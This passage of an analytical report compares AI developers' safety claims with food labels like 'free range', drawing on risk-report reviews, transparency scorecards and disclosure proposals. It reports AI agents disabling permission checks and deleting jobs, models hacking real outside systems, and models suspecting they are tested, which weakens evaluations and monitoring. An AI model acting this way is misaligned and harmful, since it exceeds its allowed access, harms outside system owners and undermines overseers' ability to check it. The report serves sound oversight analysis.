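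If METR is right, Anthropic's rating rests mostly on the limits of what its models can do rather than on its safeguards, so each more capable model makes the rating less secure unless the safeguards improve too. Similarly, a bank might correctly say that its vault is unlikely to be robbed because nobody in town owns a strong enough drill, but that reason no longer holds once someone buys one.

The reviewers had also read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for withholding some of these examples, since it wanted to keep descriptions of the weak points out of search engines and future models' training data. But people who read only the public version had reason to be more confident in the monitoring than the reviewers were.

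The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal report. Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether the evidence supported the rating, but they had little way to find out what Anthropic had left out or missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

### What the word "low" left out

Someone who saw only the rating would not have known which harms it covered. It covered catastrophic harm caused by a model's misalignment. It excluded cyberattacks by people using a model and, Mowshowitz notes, sloppy code and honest mistakes. He thinks this scope is too narrow, because an AI agent can do a lot of damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

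One incident in the report shows how hard that exclusion can be to apply. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and staff found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, which would make this an honest mistake and put it outside the rating, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm that.

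Anthropic had also been slow to notice more serious incidents. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts. In August, while assembling files for METR, staff found a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This suggests that there were few such incidents, but the seven months or so that the fourth case went unnoticed cast some doubt on the claim that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour in time.

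Most of this information comes from Anthropic itself. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, wrote that the company had disclosed a lot that it did not have to. A specialist with several days could learn far more about Anthropic's practices than anyone can learn about a free-range farm from its label. But few customers will read 186 pages, and those who do must still take the redacted parts on trust.

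METR had much better access when it examined a different part of the same report, on the risk that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk was low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer can therefore be right that a risk is low but wrong that its models are below its own threshold. Readers may not notice the difference, because both claims sound like assurances that the developer checked and found no problem.

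Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Outsiders can therefore tell how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

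### When a model suspects a test

When a model can distinguish tests from real work, it may behave well because the situation looks like a test. That result doesn't show developers how the model will behave when nothing suggests a test. Similarly, if police measure speeds only beside a visible camera, the measurements don't show how people drive elsewhere.

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic released the model in November 2026 and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as "low". In Anthropic's own tests, it had broken out of a deliberately weakened enclosure far less often than Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic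 acknowledged makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, the model's output includes suspicion of being tested in 960 of them, and the model misbehaves in ten. The developer can truthfully report a failure rate of 1%. But if all ten failures came from the 40 runs without suspicion, the rate in those runs was 25%, which may be a better guide to ordinary use. Even if none of those 40 runs had failed, the true rate without suspicion could still be as high as about 7%, because 40 runs are too few to rule that out.

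A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave worse in real use, though. It may suspect a test there too, or its suspicion may not affect its behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research altered how far a model's written reasoning treated the situation as a test. The model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned more about being tested. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the models are now more than a year old.

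A model may also behave worse if it suspects that its situation is simulated, because it has less reason to hold back when it thinks its targets are imaginary. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to real systems. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of this mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later backed away from that explanation.

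Experts who have studied the same incident can still disagree about what an improved score means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about why newer models did better, particularly whether training had improved the models or the models were more aware of being tested. A customer who sees only the better score cannot tell which explanation is right.

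Anthropic lists test awareness among the limitations of its August rating, but argues that it only partly undermines the tests. Mowshowitz objects that dangerous models are the most likely to hide their behaviour during a test, which makes the tests least reliable for the models that matter most. This objection seems right, so a pass deserves less weight than a failure. Tests are still useful, because a model that fails even when it detects the test has clearly failed.

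Developers can also monitor models in real use, often by having one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. If so, the same monitoring system could catch fewer problems after a year.

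### Scorecards for developers

Several groups score many developers at once. Stanford researchers lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what each company discloses. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' practices. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept promises they made in 2023. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues studied the documentation for 500 models that anyone can download.

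| Scorecard | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, 13 companies | Average of about 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023 |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Expert grades on 35 indicators, 8 companies | Highest grade C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House pledges, 2025 | Public evidence on eight commitments, 16 companies | Average just over 50%; OpenAI highest at 83% |
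| Chae and colleagues, January 2026 | Search of documentation for the 500 most-downloaded models on the platform Hugging Face | 75.2% had safety-specific fields; 21.2% referred to a policy on acceptable use |

Average scores in the Transparency Index don't measure the same thing each year, because the Stanford team replaced many of the indicators and changed the list of companies. The fall in the average therefore doesn't show that companies in general have become more secretive, although some have. Meta's score, for example, roughly halved between 2024 and 2025. The average rose in 2024 because the team had begun asking developers to submit information, and each disclosed new facts relevant to about 17 indicators on average. Companies may have answered mainly because their scores would be published.

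A low score on the White House pledges often means that a company has published nothing. The average score on the pledge to protect model weights (the files that hold a trained model) from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had published nothing about it. The missing FSIS files on free-range poultry are ambiguous in the same way.

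The Safety Index uses the panel's judgement, so it can cover things that are hard to count, such as whether a company has a credible plan for controlling systems more capable than people. No company got better than a D on that in either 2025 edition. Grades rose slightly elsewhere, and OpenAI went from D+ in December 2024 to C+ a year later. An expert panel can notice a vague policy that would pass a yes-or-no test, but another panel might grade the same policy differently.

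Chae and colleagues found many safety statements too general to test. Developers often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how they had tested it or when its safeguards failed. Judging by keyword counts, popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. That fits the economic argument that a seller gains little by disclosing quality if buyers don't penalise silence. But a long list of warnings can score as well on keyword counts as a careful evaluation.

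The 21.2% figure also depends on which policies the researchers counted. They left out Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models because the documentation did not refer to it. Qwen made up 19.2% of the sample, so including that policy would have raised the figure to about 40%. The exclusion is fair for measuring what a downloader would see, but it makes the figure a weaker measure of whether a policy exists.

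Developers usually reply that the scores leave out much of what they do, as Google DeepMind said of the July 2025 edition of the Safety Index. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published a model card (a summary of a model's properties and tests) only about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had described the early release as experimental, and a company that chooses when to drop that label can also choose when its promise starts to apply.

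Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied more fully in October 2026 to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin had listed nine actions that he thought fitted badly with Anthropic's reputation for safety, including dropping its commitment to pause and sending the letter to Congress about the hacking incidents (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better, but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biology questions aggressively. Those costs are evidence that the company cares about safety, but they don't address the narrower complaint that it made a promise and then withdrew it.

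### Safetywashing

Critics call it "safetywashing" when a company presents ordinary work as progress on safety. Adam Scholl used the word as the title of a 2022 essay, by analogy with greenwashing. *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, defines the word more precisely as misrepresenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

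The researchers gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and then checked how closely results on safety tests followed that score. For some well-known safety tests the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. One of these was TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common myths. A more knowledgeable model will do better on it even if nobody has tried to make the model more honest. Other safety tests had little correlation with capability, and on some, such as tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse.

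A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that gives fewer wrong medical answers is safer for patients, whatever the reason. But the developer would probably have made that improvement anyway, so it isn't evidence of extra effort on safety. It also may not protect anyone if someone misuses a capable model.

Researchers then tried to design tests that separate the two. For a 2025 benchmark called MASK, Ren and another group of colleagues first asked a model a question neutrally to get its normal answer, then pressured it to say something else. If it contradicted its earlier answer, they counted this as a lie, whether or not the earlier answer was true. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. When OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly safer" than its predecessor, knowing how many of the underlying tests a more capable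 but no safer model would also have passed would help readers.

### How people read AI labels

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302. A certification label increased people's trust in AI and their stated willingness to use it, for both minor and important decisions. Participants thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but it did less to ease others, such as whether the system gave good answers.

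Another experiment, *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found a weaker effect. Seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the organisation that had issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they also understood these seals least. This combination is the most likely to produce a meaning gap, because people rely on a check without knowing what it covers.

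Both studies measured what people said about hypothetical systems, and neither tested professional buyers. A hospital or bank can read a certificate's scope and ask for the audit report, so it should interpret safety claims better than the public does. There seems to be no experiment on whether its staff actually take these steps.

Climate research offers some indirect evidence about how people read words such as "low" and "unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) officially defines such terms, and "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the panel's reports. People generally interpreted the words as less extreme than the IPCC intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers. Anthropic doesn't publish numbers for "low"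 and "very low", so readers can't use them to correct their first impression. Some readers could take "very low" to mean a higher risk than Anthropic intended, which is the opposite of what critics fear.

AI toys can carry safety seals that cover only a narrow part of their risks. The maker of the Miko 3, a talking robot for children, advertises a kidSAFE seal for compliance with American rules on children's privacy. In November 2025 PIRG, a consumer group, reported that the robot told testers where to find matches and plastic bags even after they had set the user's age to five. The seal may have been accurate about privacy, but a parent who sees the word "kidSAFE" could easily assume that someone had checked what the robot says to children.

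PIRG found worse behaviour in Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy that used an OpenAI model. The bear told testers where to find knives and discussed sex in detail. FoloToy suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access. Later that month FoloToy put the bear back on sale, saying it had reviewed and strengthened the safeguards. Testers can catch problems like these by talking to a toy for an afternoon, so "safe for children" is much easier to check than a claim about catastrophic risk.

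### Meaning gap, drift or false label?

The seal experiments suggest a meaning gap, but nobody has measured one for the largest developers' safety claims. Doing so would require surveying people about what they think Anthropic's "low" covers and comparing their answers with the report. Many would probably be surprised that it leaves out honest mistakes, but this is a guess. The polls on free-range poultry are much better evidence than anything available for AI.

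Anthropic's risk ratings are dated, so they can be used to test for drift. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggested that some of the report's conclusions might be overconfident. Anthropic used almost the same phrase in February 2026. In another risk document, it kept "very low" but added that the risk was higher than before. It then changed the rating to "low" in August. A reader who followed only the ratings would have learned of the increase late, although Anthropic did disclose it.

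The scope of the rating changed too. In February, Anthropic included sabotage that a model might commit "inadvertently", and mentioned innocent mistakes as a possible cause. By August it had excluded honest mistakes. That change alone should have lowered the rating, so the rise from "very low" to "low" is slightly more worrying than it looks. It also means the two ratings aren't strictly comparable, so a future return to "very low" wouldn't necessarily mean the risk had fallen to its February level.

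The clearest mismatch between claim and practice concerns biological weapons. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed for its most capable models included automatic filters that block dangerous requests and manual vetting of users exempt from those filters. But from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside data vendors used its models without the filters, and only the vendors had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the recording of what they would have caught. When Anthropic discovered this, it reviewed the transcripts it still had, found no evidence of concerning misuse, disclosed the lapse and raised the risk rating.

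The claim was wrong about part of Anthropic's traffic, much as "raised without antibiotics" was wrong about some cattle, and Anthropic apparently did not know. Readers had not misunderstood it. The lapse began in the same month that Anthropic introduced this level of protection, so practice had never fully matched the description and could not have drifted from it. A clearer definition of "very low" would not have revealed the error, because finding it required someone to check whether the filters were on.

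## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

AI safety claims meet most of the conditions under which producers' practices weaken while the label stays the same. The least certain condition is exposure, because far more people watch the largest AI developers than watch chicken farms.

### The conditions for drift, applied to AI

A label can drift only if the seller gains from using it. With poultry the gain is a higher price, but nobody seems to have measured what customers would pay for a safer AI model. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument about used cars to AI and concludes that a careful developer can't charge a premium. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital investors, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they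 had in-house expertise, and 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good. The survey was small and measured opinions, but it suggests investors would like to reward safety and often have to rely on what companies tell them.

A safety claim can also benefit a company politically. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it called for the law to go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might hold back OpenAI's competitors, and the request could also help the company show regulators and investors that it favours safe development. Perdue had similarly mixed motives when it asked for a stricter definition of "pasture raised".

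Weaker safety practices are cheaper for AI companies, since testing takes staff and computing power, and safeguards delay releases and annoy some customers. A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, shows how a company might adopt a cheaper practice while making the same safety claim. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and its framework called for special safeguards at that level to protect against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

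OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its wording "ambiguous". OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI had always meant the rule this way, in which case the standard hadn't weakened, or had reinterpreted it in a way that made compliance easier to claim. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

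Customers can check some AI safety claims but not those about catastrophic risk, which outside reviewers mostly examine by invitation. Whether the risk of exposure deters a developer depends on what it would lose. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost it $50 million in sales. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a developer certain to be caught in one violation would still gain by skipping the tests unless exposure also cost it more than $49 million through lost customers, staff or political goodwill. If the chance of exposure were 50%, the other losses would have to exceed $99 million. Losses that large are plausible for the biggest developers, but the fine adds very little to the deterrent.

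The last condition is that some sellers now do more than the minimum. AI developers can easily meet this condition because the legal minimum is so low. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described it as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Almost any serious testing exceeds that, so developers who do such testing could cut back a lot and still meet the minimum.

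Terms that many companies share change meaning faster than terms one company defines for itself, so "safe" is more vulnerable to this than OpenAI's "High" or Anthropic's "low". However, a company can still keep its own term while doing less to meet it.

### What the two cases share

The best argument for the comparison is that poultry and AI officials both left details to producers, for much the same reason. FSIS refused to codify "free range" partly because farming practices keep changing. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) gives a similar reason for the design of SB 53: AI changes so fast that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies. California therefore set requirements "that companies can fill in as they establish best practices" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

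This reason for waiting is much better for AI than for chicken. Doors and yards have changed little in 20 years, while a test that was hard for AI models a year ago may now be too easy to be useful. But a good reason can also justify a longer delay. If officials could put off defining outdoor access for decades, they could put off defining an acceptable level of AI risk for at least as long, and they would always be right that the technology was still changing.

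Illinois has also joined California and New York in enacting rules of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). FSIS at least publishes its guideline, whereas the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

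Reviewers in both fields work from the seller's documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers can also substantially influence when reviews happen, what they cover and whether they are published. A poultry company at least can't choose whether FSIS reads its application.

### What is different about AI

Safety is harder to measure than outdoor space. An inspector can check that each chicken has 5 square feet of range, but no instrument measures whether a model is safe. The word "safe" covers weapons, cyberattacks, bad medical advice and models that deceive their users, and experts disagree about which matter most. Suppose a developer tests one model for ten dangers and a model released two years later for eight, and calls both safe. It may have become less careful, or it may have replaced ten poor tests with eight good ones. This ambiguity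 makes drift more likely, because a developer can weaken its practice without breaking any clear rule. It also makes drift harder to prove, and critics may mistake an honest disagreement about methods for a decline.

Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't visit most farms. Anyone with an account can send a model the same 500 dangerous requests every few months and count how many it answers. This makes drift less likely in behaviour that customers can see, but it doesn't show what happens inside the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, or give certain customers versions with fewer safeguards.

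The Hugging Face incident began in this hidden part of the business. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that the company had been testing the hacking skills of an agent powered by two models, one of them unreleased. The agent was supposed to be unable to reach the internet, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. Testing by customers would not have revealed a weakness in that containment.

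There are also few frontier developers, and they get a lot of attention. The Midas Project made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex within about a week of the release, while the Animal Welfare Institute waited roughly four years for FSIS's free-range files. Rivals watch too, and American law lets a company sue a competitor over deceptive advertising, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when it sued Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink.

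All this attention makes silent drift less likely, but it can also discourage disclosure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a company that discloses little avoids this problem. Developers may respond by making vaguer claims or by openly loosening their published terms. Both responses leave readers knowing less, though neither is drift as defined here.

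Large customers can demand evidence, which also makes drift less likely. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite SOC 2, an independent auditing standard for how service companies protect their customers' data. It was voluntary, but it became effectively compulsory, without a law, when corporate buyers began to insist on it. Supermarkets could demand similar evidence from chicken producers. But a business asks for SOC 2 because a leak of its data would hurt it. It has less reason to pay for an audit of whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon. Pressure from buyers should therefore do more to keep AI companies honest about privacy and reliability than about catastrophic risk.

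That limit matters because AI can harm people who never bought it. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe "poses an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States", not just to its customers. Even if every customer fully understood a model's risks, many might still choose it because it was cheaper or better at their work. Most of the damage would fall on others, so better-informed purchasing would not be enough to prevent it. Buyers would also have less reason to punish drift, which makes drift more likely.

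Free-range labels and AI safety claims can both concern someone other than the customer. Many shoppers knowingly pay extra for the chicken's sake, but a company that buys a coding model probably isn't thinking about other people's servers. Unlike chickens, the owners of those servers may have legal claims of their own, though existing safety law can fail to cover them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack and that State Senator Scott Wiener thinks this gap was a mistake.

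The United States has no general system for approving AI safety claims before release. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials can still intervene in other ways. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic suspended access to powerful models that same month, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the government raised national security concerns.

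Nobody has to approve an AI safety claim before customers see it, which probably makes drift slightly more likely. The effect is small because FSIS only checks poultry claims against a loose standard. FSIS approval also protects poultry companies from most lawsuits by shoppers, and AI developers have no such protection.

### Proposals to copy food labels

Several writers have proposed AI labels modelled on food and medicine labels. An article from the business school IMD recommends "nutrition labels" to help non-technical people judge AI systems, and cites a survey in which 69% of consumers said they would pay more for products with recognisable quality and safety standards. In a 2024 interview with MIT News, a researcher suggested labels like those on prescription drugs. Developers would write the first version, and someone would validate their claims before people used the system.

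*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the main argument against copying food labels, which is that American nutrition labels work less well than their admirers assume. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and USDA both later stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

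The vitamin figure is more than 30 years old, and the paper is about disclosing training data, not safety claims, but the figure is still a useful warning for AI. A nutrition label has a standard format and reports quantities that a laboratory can measure. Nobody has anything close to that for "low risk". If regulators couldn't keep up with vitamin labels, they will find AI harder, especially because government agencies employ few AI experts, as Shen and colleagues note.

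Labels can also fail by warning too much. After the US made companies disclose sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting sesame than for leaving it out. AI developers could similarly rate every new model "High" as a precaution. That might be good for safety, but the rating would no longer help anyone tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one.

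### The problem with choosing a known failure

"Free range" is a natural choice for this comparison because people already know it as a disappointing label, so it can't be used to estimate how often such labels fail. Suppose there are 100 labels whose sellers set the terms. A writer could find a failed one just as easily if five had failed as if 90 had. Labels that work well also attract few petitions, surveys or lawsuits, so there is less evidence about them.

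The other food claims discussed earlier don't solve this, since most are well documented because somebody complained. Brundage and colleagues compare a more varied set of industries. The safety mark of the testing company UL appears on 22 billion products a year. In the European Union, manufacturers can declare many of their own products safe, but they must test them against common standards, keep technical records and accept legal responsibility.

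Self-certification went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself, on authority delegated by the aviation regulator, and two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived "undue pressure" from management.

These examples show that sellers' claims can hold up under some arrangements and fail under others, but they don't give a failure rate either. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to adopt auditing, and picked the examples for their lessons about it. To estimate the rate fairly, a researcher would need to list every label term that companies were using in, say, 2000, without knowing what happened next, and then follow each one. Nobody appears to have done this.

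Without dated measurements of farm practice, we can't tell from the free-range record whether producers weakened their practices over time. The record therefore supports only the prediction that people will misread AI safety claims. Any prediction that developers will quietly weaken their practices has to rest on the economic argument.

### Predictions that could prove wrong

Most people will think that a rating such as Anthropic's "low" covers more than it does. This prediction would be wrong if a representative survey found that most respondents knew, without reading the report, that the August 2026 rating excluded deliberate misuse by people and a model's honest mistakes. It is the most likely of the predictions to be right, and the only one that the poultry surveys support directly.

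Developers will loosen their published thresholds more often than they will fail to meet thresholds they leave unchanged, because outsiders compare each model with the published text. Researchers could test this by collecting every change to the major developers' frameworks up to the end of 2028 and asking readers who don't know which company wrote each change whether it made the rules stricter or looser. The prediction is wrong if stricter changes are at least as common as looser ones, or if audits find more cases of developers failing to meet unchanged thresholds than of developers loosening them.

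If safety practices weaken while the claim stays the same, they will weaken mostly inside companies, in areas such as monitoring staff's use of models or securing test environments. Outsiders can repeat their tests on released models, so developers have more reason to maintain safeguards in those models. Checking this prediction requires at least two dated reviews of the same company's internal practices, with similar access each time. The prediction would be wrong if those practices held steady while the company's released models became easier to misuse under an unchanged safety claim.

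Large customers will demand outside evidence about data security and reliability well before they demand it about catastrophic risk. A sample of contracts that governments and large companies sign in 2028 would refute this prediction if the contracts required independent checks of a developer's catastrophic-risk claims about as often as data-security audits.

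## Which disclosure and certification rules would keep an AI safety label informative?

An AI safety label can fail because readers misunderstand it, because it is false, or because readers cannot compare it with a rival's label. Few rules help with more than one of these problems. If a developer has to explain what it means by "safe", readers will understand the label better, but the explanation may be untrue. An auditor may catch an untrue claim, but readers may still think the certificate covers more than it does.

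Every rule imposes costs and gives companies a reason to look for the cheapest way to comply. Disclosure rules usually cost less than certification.

### Disclosure rules

The simplest rule would require a developer to state next to the claim which dangers it covers and which it leaves out. Anthropic, for example, could have added one sentence to its "low" rating of August 2026 saying that the rating excluded misuse and honest mistakes. The sentence has to be prominent, since few people in the "Product of USA" survey remembered a claim in plain text.

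A developer can get around this rule by choosing a flattering explanation, as when a label explains "humanely raised" as meaning fed a vegetarian diet. Requiring every developer to fill in the same list of dangers, even if only with "not tested", would make this harder, because readers would see which dangers a developer hadn't tested for.

Numbers on a common scale would help buyers compare products. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI "nutrition labels" that software can read. A developer would report at least one overall fairness measure and one that compares groups of people, the energy the model uses in a standard test, and a summary of where its training data came from. A hospital's purchasing software could then compare 100 models without anyone having to read a document for each.

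Bias, energy use and data sources are easier to standardize than most safety risks, but none of them shows whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A buyer could mistake good scores on them for general safety. Wasi and colleagues also accept that no single definition of fairness is correct, so they would let developers choose a measure and document the choice. Each developer could then pick the measure on which it does best, and buyers could not compare the results.

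Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. It spread because the US government began requiring suppliers to provide it. But a component is either in the program or not, whereas two competent testers can disagree about how dangerous a model is.

A regulator could also reserve certain words for products that meet a minimum standard, as the EU does for free-range poultry. This makes the words' meaning clearer and products easier to compare, but someone has to choose the minimum, and companies can switch to an unreserved word such as "responsible". Reserved terms would work best for narrow products. No minimum standard could justify calling a general-purpose model "safe" without qualification, so a better rule would ban the word on its own and allow only phrases that name a use or a danger.

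Claims also need a date and a model version. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each certificate to list the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it covers, and to lapse when any of these changes significantly. A developer could try to keep its certificate by calling every change minor, so the rule would have to define a major change, and there is no consensus yet on how to do that.

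Downloadable models also need a record of the models they came from. Suppose a small company downloads a model, retrains it to write advertisements, and repeats the original developer's safety score. The retraining may have weakened the safeguards behind that score. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would list the models a new model was derived from or learned from, describe how its developer trained it to behave, and report the results of safety tests.

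In their review of 500 popular models, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which generally don't allow limits on use. This also creates a problem for claims such as "safe when used according to our policy". If a safety claim depends on users obeying a policy, the label should state whether they are legally required to obey it.

Connecticut's disclosure rule for AI subscriptions could serve as a model for reporting changes to safety labels. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the final version of HB 5222, requires sellers to tell customers in writing about limits on the service and, at renewal, to point out any that are new or different. The rule covers commercial terms rather than safety, and applies to systems with more than a million users a month, according to OLR (2026), the legislature's research office. But a similar notice for safety claims, listing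 any test the developer had dropped or threshold it had raised, would make it much easier to see when a label's meaning had changed.

### Rewriting "safe for children"

Suppose a company sells a talking bear and prints "safe for children" on the box. The table adds one kind of disclosure at a time. All the details are invented.

| What the rule adds | Wording on the box | What a parent learns |
|---|---|---|
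| Nothing | "Safe for children" | Almost nothing |
| An explanation | "For ages 5 to 8. We tested whether the bear gives unsafe answers about sex, self-harm, weapons and dangerous household objects." | Which dangers the maker considered |
| Exclusions | "We did not test privacy, emotional dependence, or conversations longer than 30 minutes." | Which dangers the claim leaves out |
| A number | "The bear gave 6 unsafe answers in 3,000 test conversations." | How often it failed |
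| A date and version | "We tested software version 4.2 in October 2026. This claim ends when the software changes, or in October 2027." | Whether the claim still applies |
| An outside check | "A laboratory chosen by the regulator repeated 600 of the tests and found similar results." | Whether anyone else has checked |

The full text has fewer than 100 words, so it would fit on the back of the box. The front could show "Tested for ages 5 to 8: 6 unsafe answers in 3,000 conversations".

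Six failures in 3,000 is 0.2%. At that rate, a child who had ten conversations a day would get an unsafe answer about every 50 days. The rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower, because testers bring up dangerous subjects on purpose. A maker that tests its bear harder will report a higher failure rate, so parents can compare two bears only if both makers use the same tests.

The number of tests matters too. A rival that reports no unsafe answers in 100 conversations appears to have the safer bear, but that bear's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, 15 times the first bear's measured rate. A good rule would therefore set a minimum number of tests. It would also keep some questions secret, so that makers could not simply train their bears to answer them well.

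The disclosure rule would have to be compulsory for any maker that uses the phrase "safe for children". Otherwise, a maker that admits its toy bear gave six unsafe answers will probably lose sales to one that prints only the phrase, even if the first maker's bear is better.

### Signed and machine-checkable records

The maker of the bear could also put its full test record online with a digital signature. Anyone could confirm that the record came from the maker and that nobody had changed it since. The signature would stop the maker from quietly editing the record after an accident, but it would not show that the tests took place or that the maker reported the results honestly.

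Tamper-evident logs offer more protection. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone deletes or changes an old result, the codes that follow no longer match. A company can still cheat by running the tests ten times and logging only the best run. Testers can reduce that risk by logging the test plan in advance and having the test software record every run.

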